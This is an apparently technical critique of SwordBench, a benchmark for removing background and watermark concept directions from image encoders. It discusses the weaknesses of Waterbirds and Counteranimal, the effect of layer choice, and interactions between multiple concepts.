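Counteranimal is a disputed measure of how much a model relies on backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) objects that it separates easy pictures from hard ones rather than one background from another, and *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that backgrounds alone can't account for the accuracy gaps reported for CLIP. If the pictures with uncommon backgrounds are also harder for other reasons, such as smaller or partly hidden animals, removing the background could not fully close the gap, so a small gain would not prove that the direction is poor.

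*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses the same photographs for a better test. It pairs animals that look alike, such as the ptarmigan and the prairie chicken, trains a classifier with each animal on its own background, and includes the swapped combinations in the test. On the swapped images, a classifier that relies on the background mistakes one animal for the other, which is a much more specific error than a general loss of accuracy among 37 animals.

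### Why the benchmark distrusts Waterbirds

Zaigrajew and colleagues call Waterbirds a low-quality dataset because its two concepts are opposite ends of one axis, so they report its results only in an appendix. Every picture has either a land or a water background, so a direction towards water also points away from land. With the mean-difference method, the cosine between the land and water directions was −0.76 in CLIP, −0.82 in SigLIP and −0.50 in DINOv2.

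This distorts the measures of how well a method separates concepts. Removing "water" should also remove "land", since they are the same distinction, but cross-concept robustness counts that as interference. Maximum similarity makes the opposite error and scores the two as well separated, because a negative cosine counts as very low similarity.

The cosines are also evidence about whether water changes a landbird's representation in the same way as a waterbird's. Zaigrajew and colleagues derived the "land" direction from landbirds only and the "water" direction from waterbirds only, because randomly sampled examples had given them directions aligned with the birds. If the background had the same effect on both kinds of bird and there were no noise, the cosine would be −1. In DINOv2 it is only −0.50. Noise must explain some of the gap, because the training set has only 56 waterbirds on land,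 but the background may also affect the two kinds of bird differently.

For the studies that rely on Waterbirds, the criticism matters less for accuracy than for claims about concepts. The gains in worst-group accuracy that Gupta and colleagues, Vitry and colleagues, and Joseph and colleagues achieved are still real, because breaking the link between bird and background requires only one axis. But Waterbirds can't show whether a method removed the water background in particular or just whatever distinguishes the two halves of the dataset, such as brightness or colour. It also can't show whether removing one background spares the others, because there is only one other. "Low-quality" is a little harsh for a dataset that works well for testing worst-group accuracy, but Waterbirds is a poor basis for calling a direction specific to its concept.

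Researchers still use Waterbirds. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) switches off components of CLIP that a language model rates as related to backgrounds or locations, and tests the result on that dataset. Spawrious, which *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses, would allow a stricter test. It shows four dog breeds on six backgrounds: desert, jungle, dirt, snow, beach and mountain. One could remove the concept "beach" from the classifier and check whether it handles snow and desert as before.

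### One layer, one concept at a time

SwordBench projects only at the final layer, which makes the sixteen directions comparable, but their ranking may not hold at other layers. Delzer and Bender found that the best layer for the same task and attribute could differ between two versions of a dataset, and Joseph and colleagues' largest gains on Waterbirds came from a middle layer of CLIP. A watermark is a simple visual feature, so an earlier layer may represent it more separately from the object. SwordBench can't test this, and Zaigrajew and colleagues leave it to future work.

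They also leave out the removal of several concepts at once, except on Counteranimal. Real classifiers often rely on more than one misleading attribute, and correcting for one can make them rely more on another. Li and colleagues, who introduced ImageNet-W in 2023, documented this problem and called it Whac-A-Mole. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that there is still no theory of when it happens. A direction could score well in SwordBench and still make the classifier rely more on another misleading attribute. Cross-concept robustness doesn't rule this out, because it measures whether a concept stays detectable, not how heavily the classifier relies on it.

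The benchmark doesn't move a direction from one dataset to another either. On ImageNet-W, the test pictures are new, but the word, its lettering and how it is printed are the same as in the examples. This is an easier test than the one Joseph and colleagues' text features passed.

SwordBench compares directions only with each other. Its counterpart for language models, *AxBench*, also tested ordinary alternatives on two Gemma models and found that prompting steered them better than every method that edited representations. For image classifiers, the obvious alternative is to refit the last layer on a balanced set of pictures, as in deep feature reweighting. This would take little computation, since the encoders are frozen and the representations are already stored. The result would show whether even the best of the sixteen directions is worth using when such a set is available.
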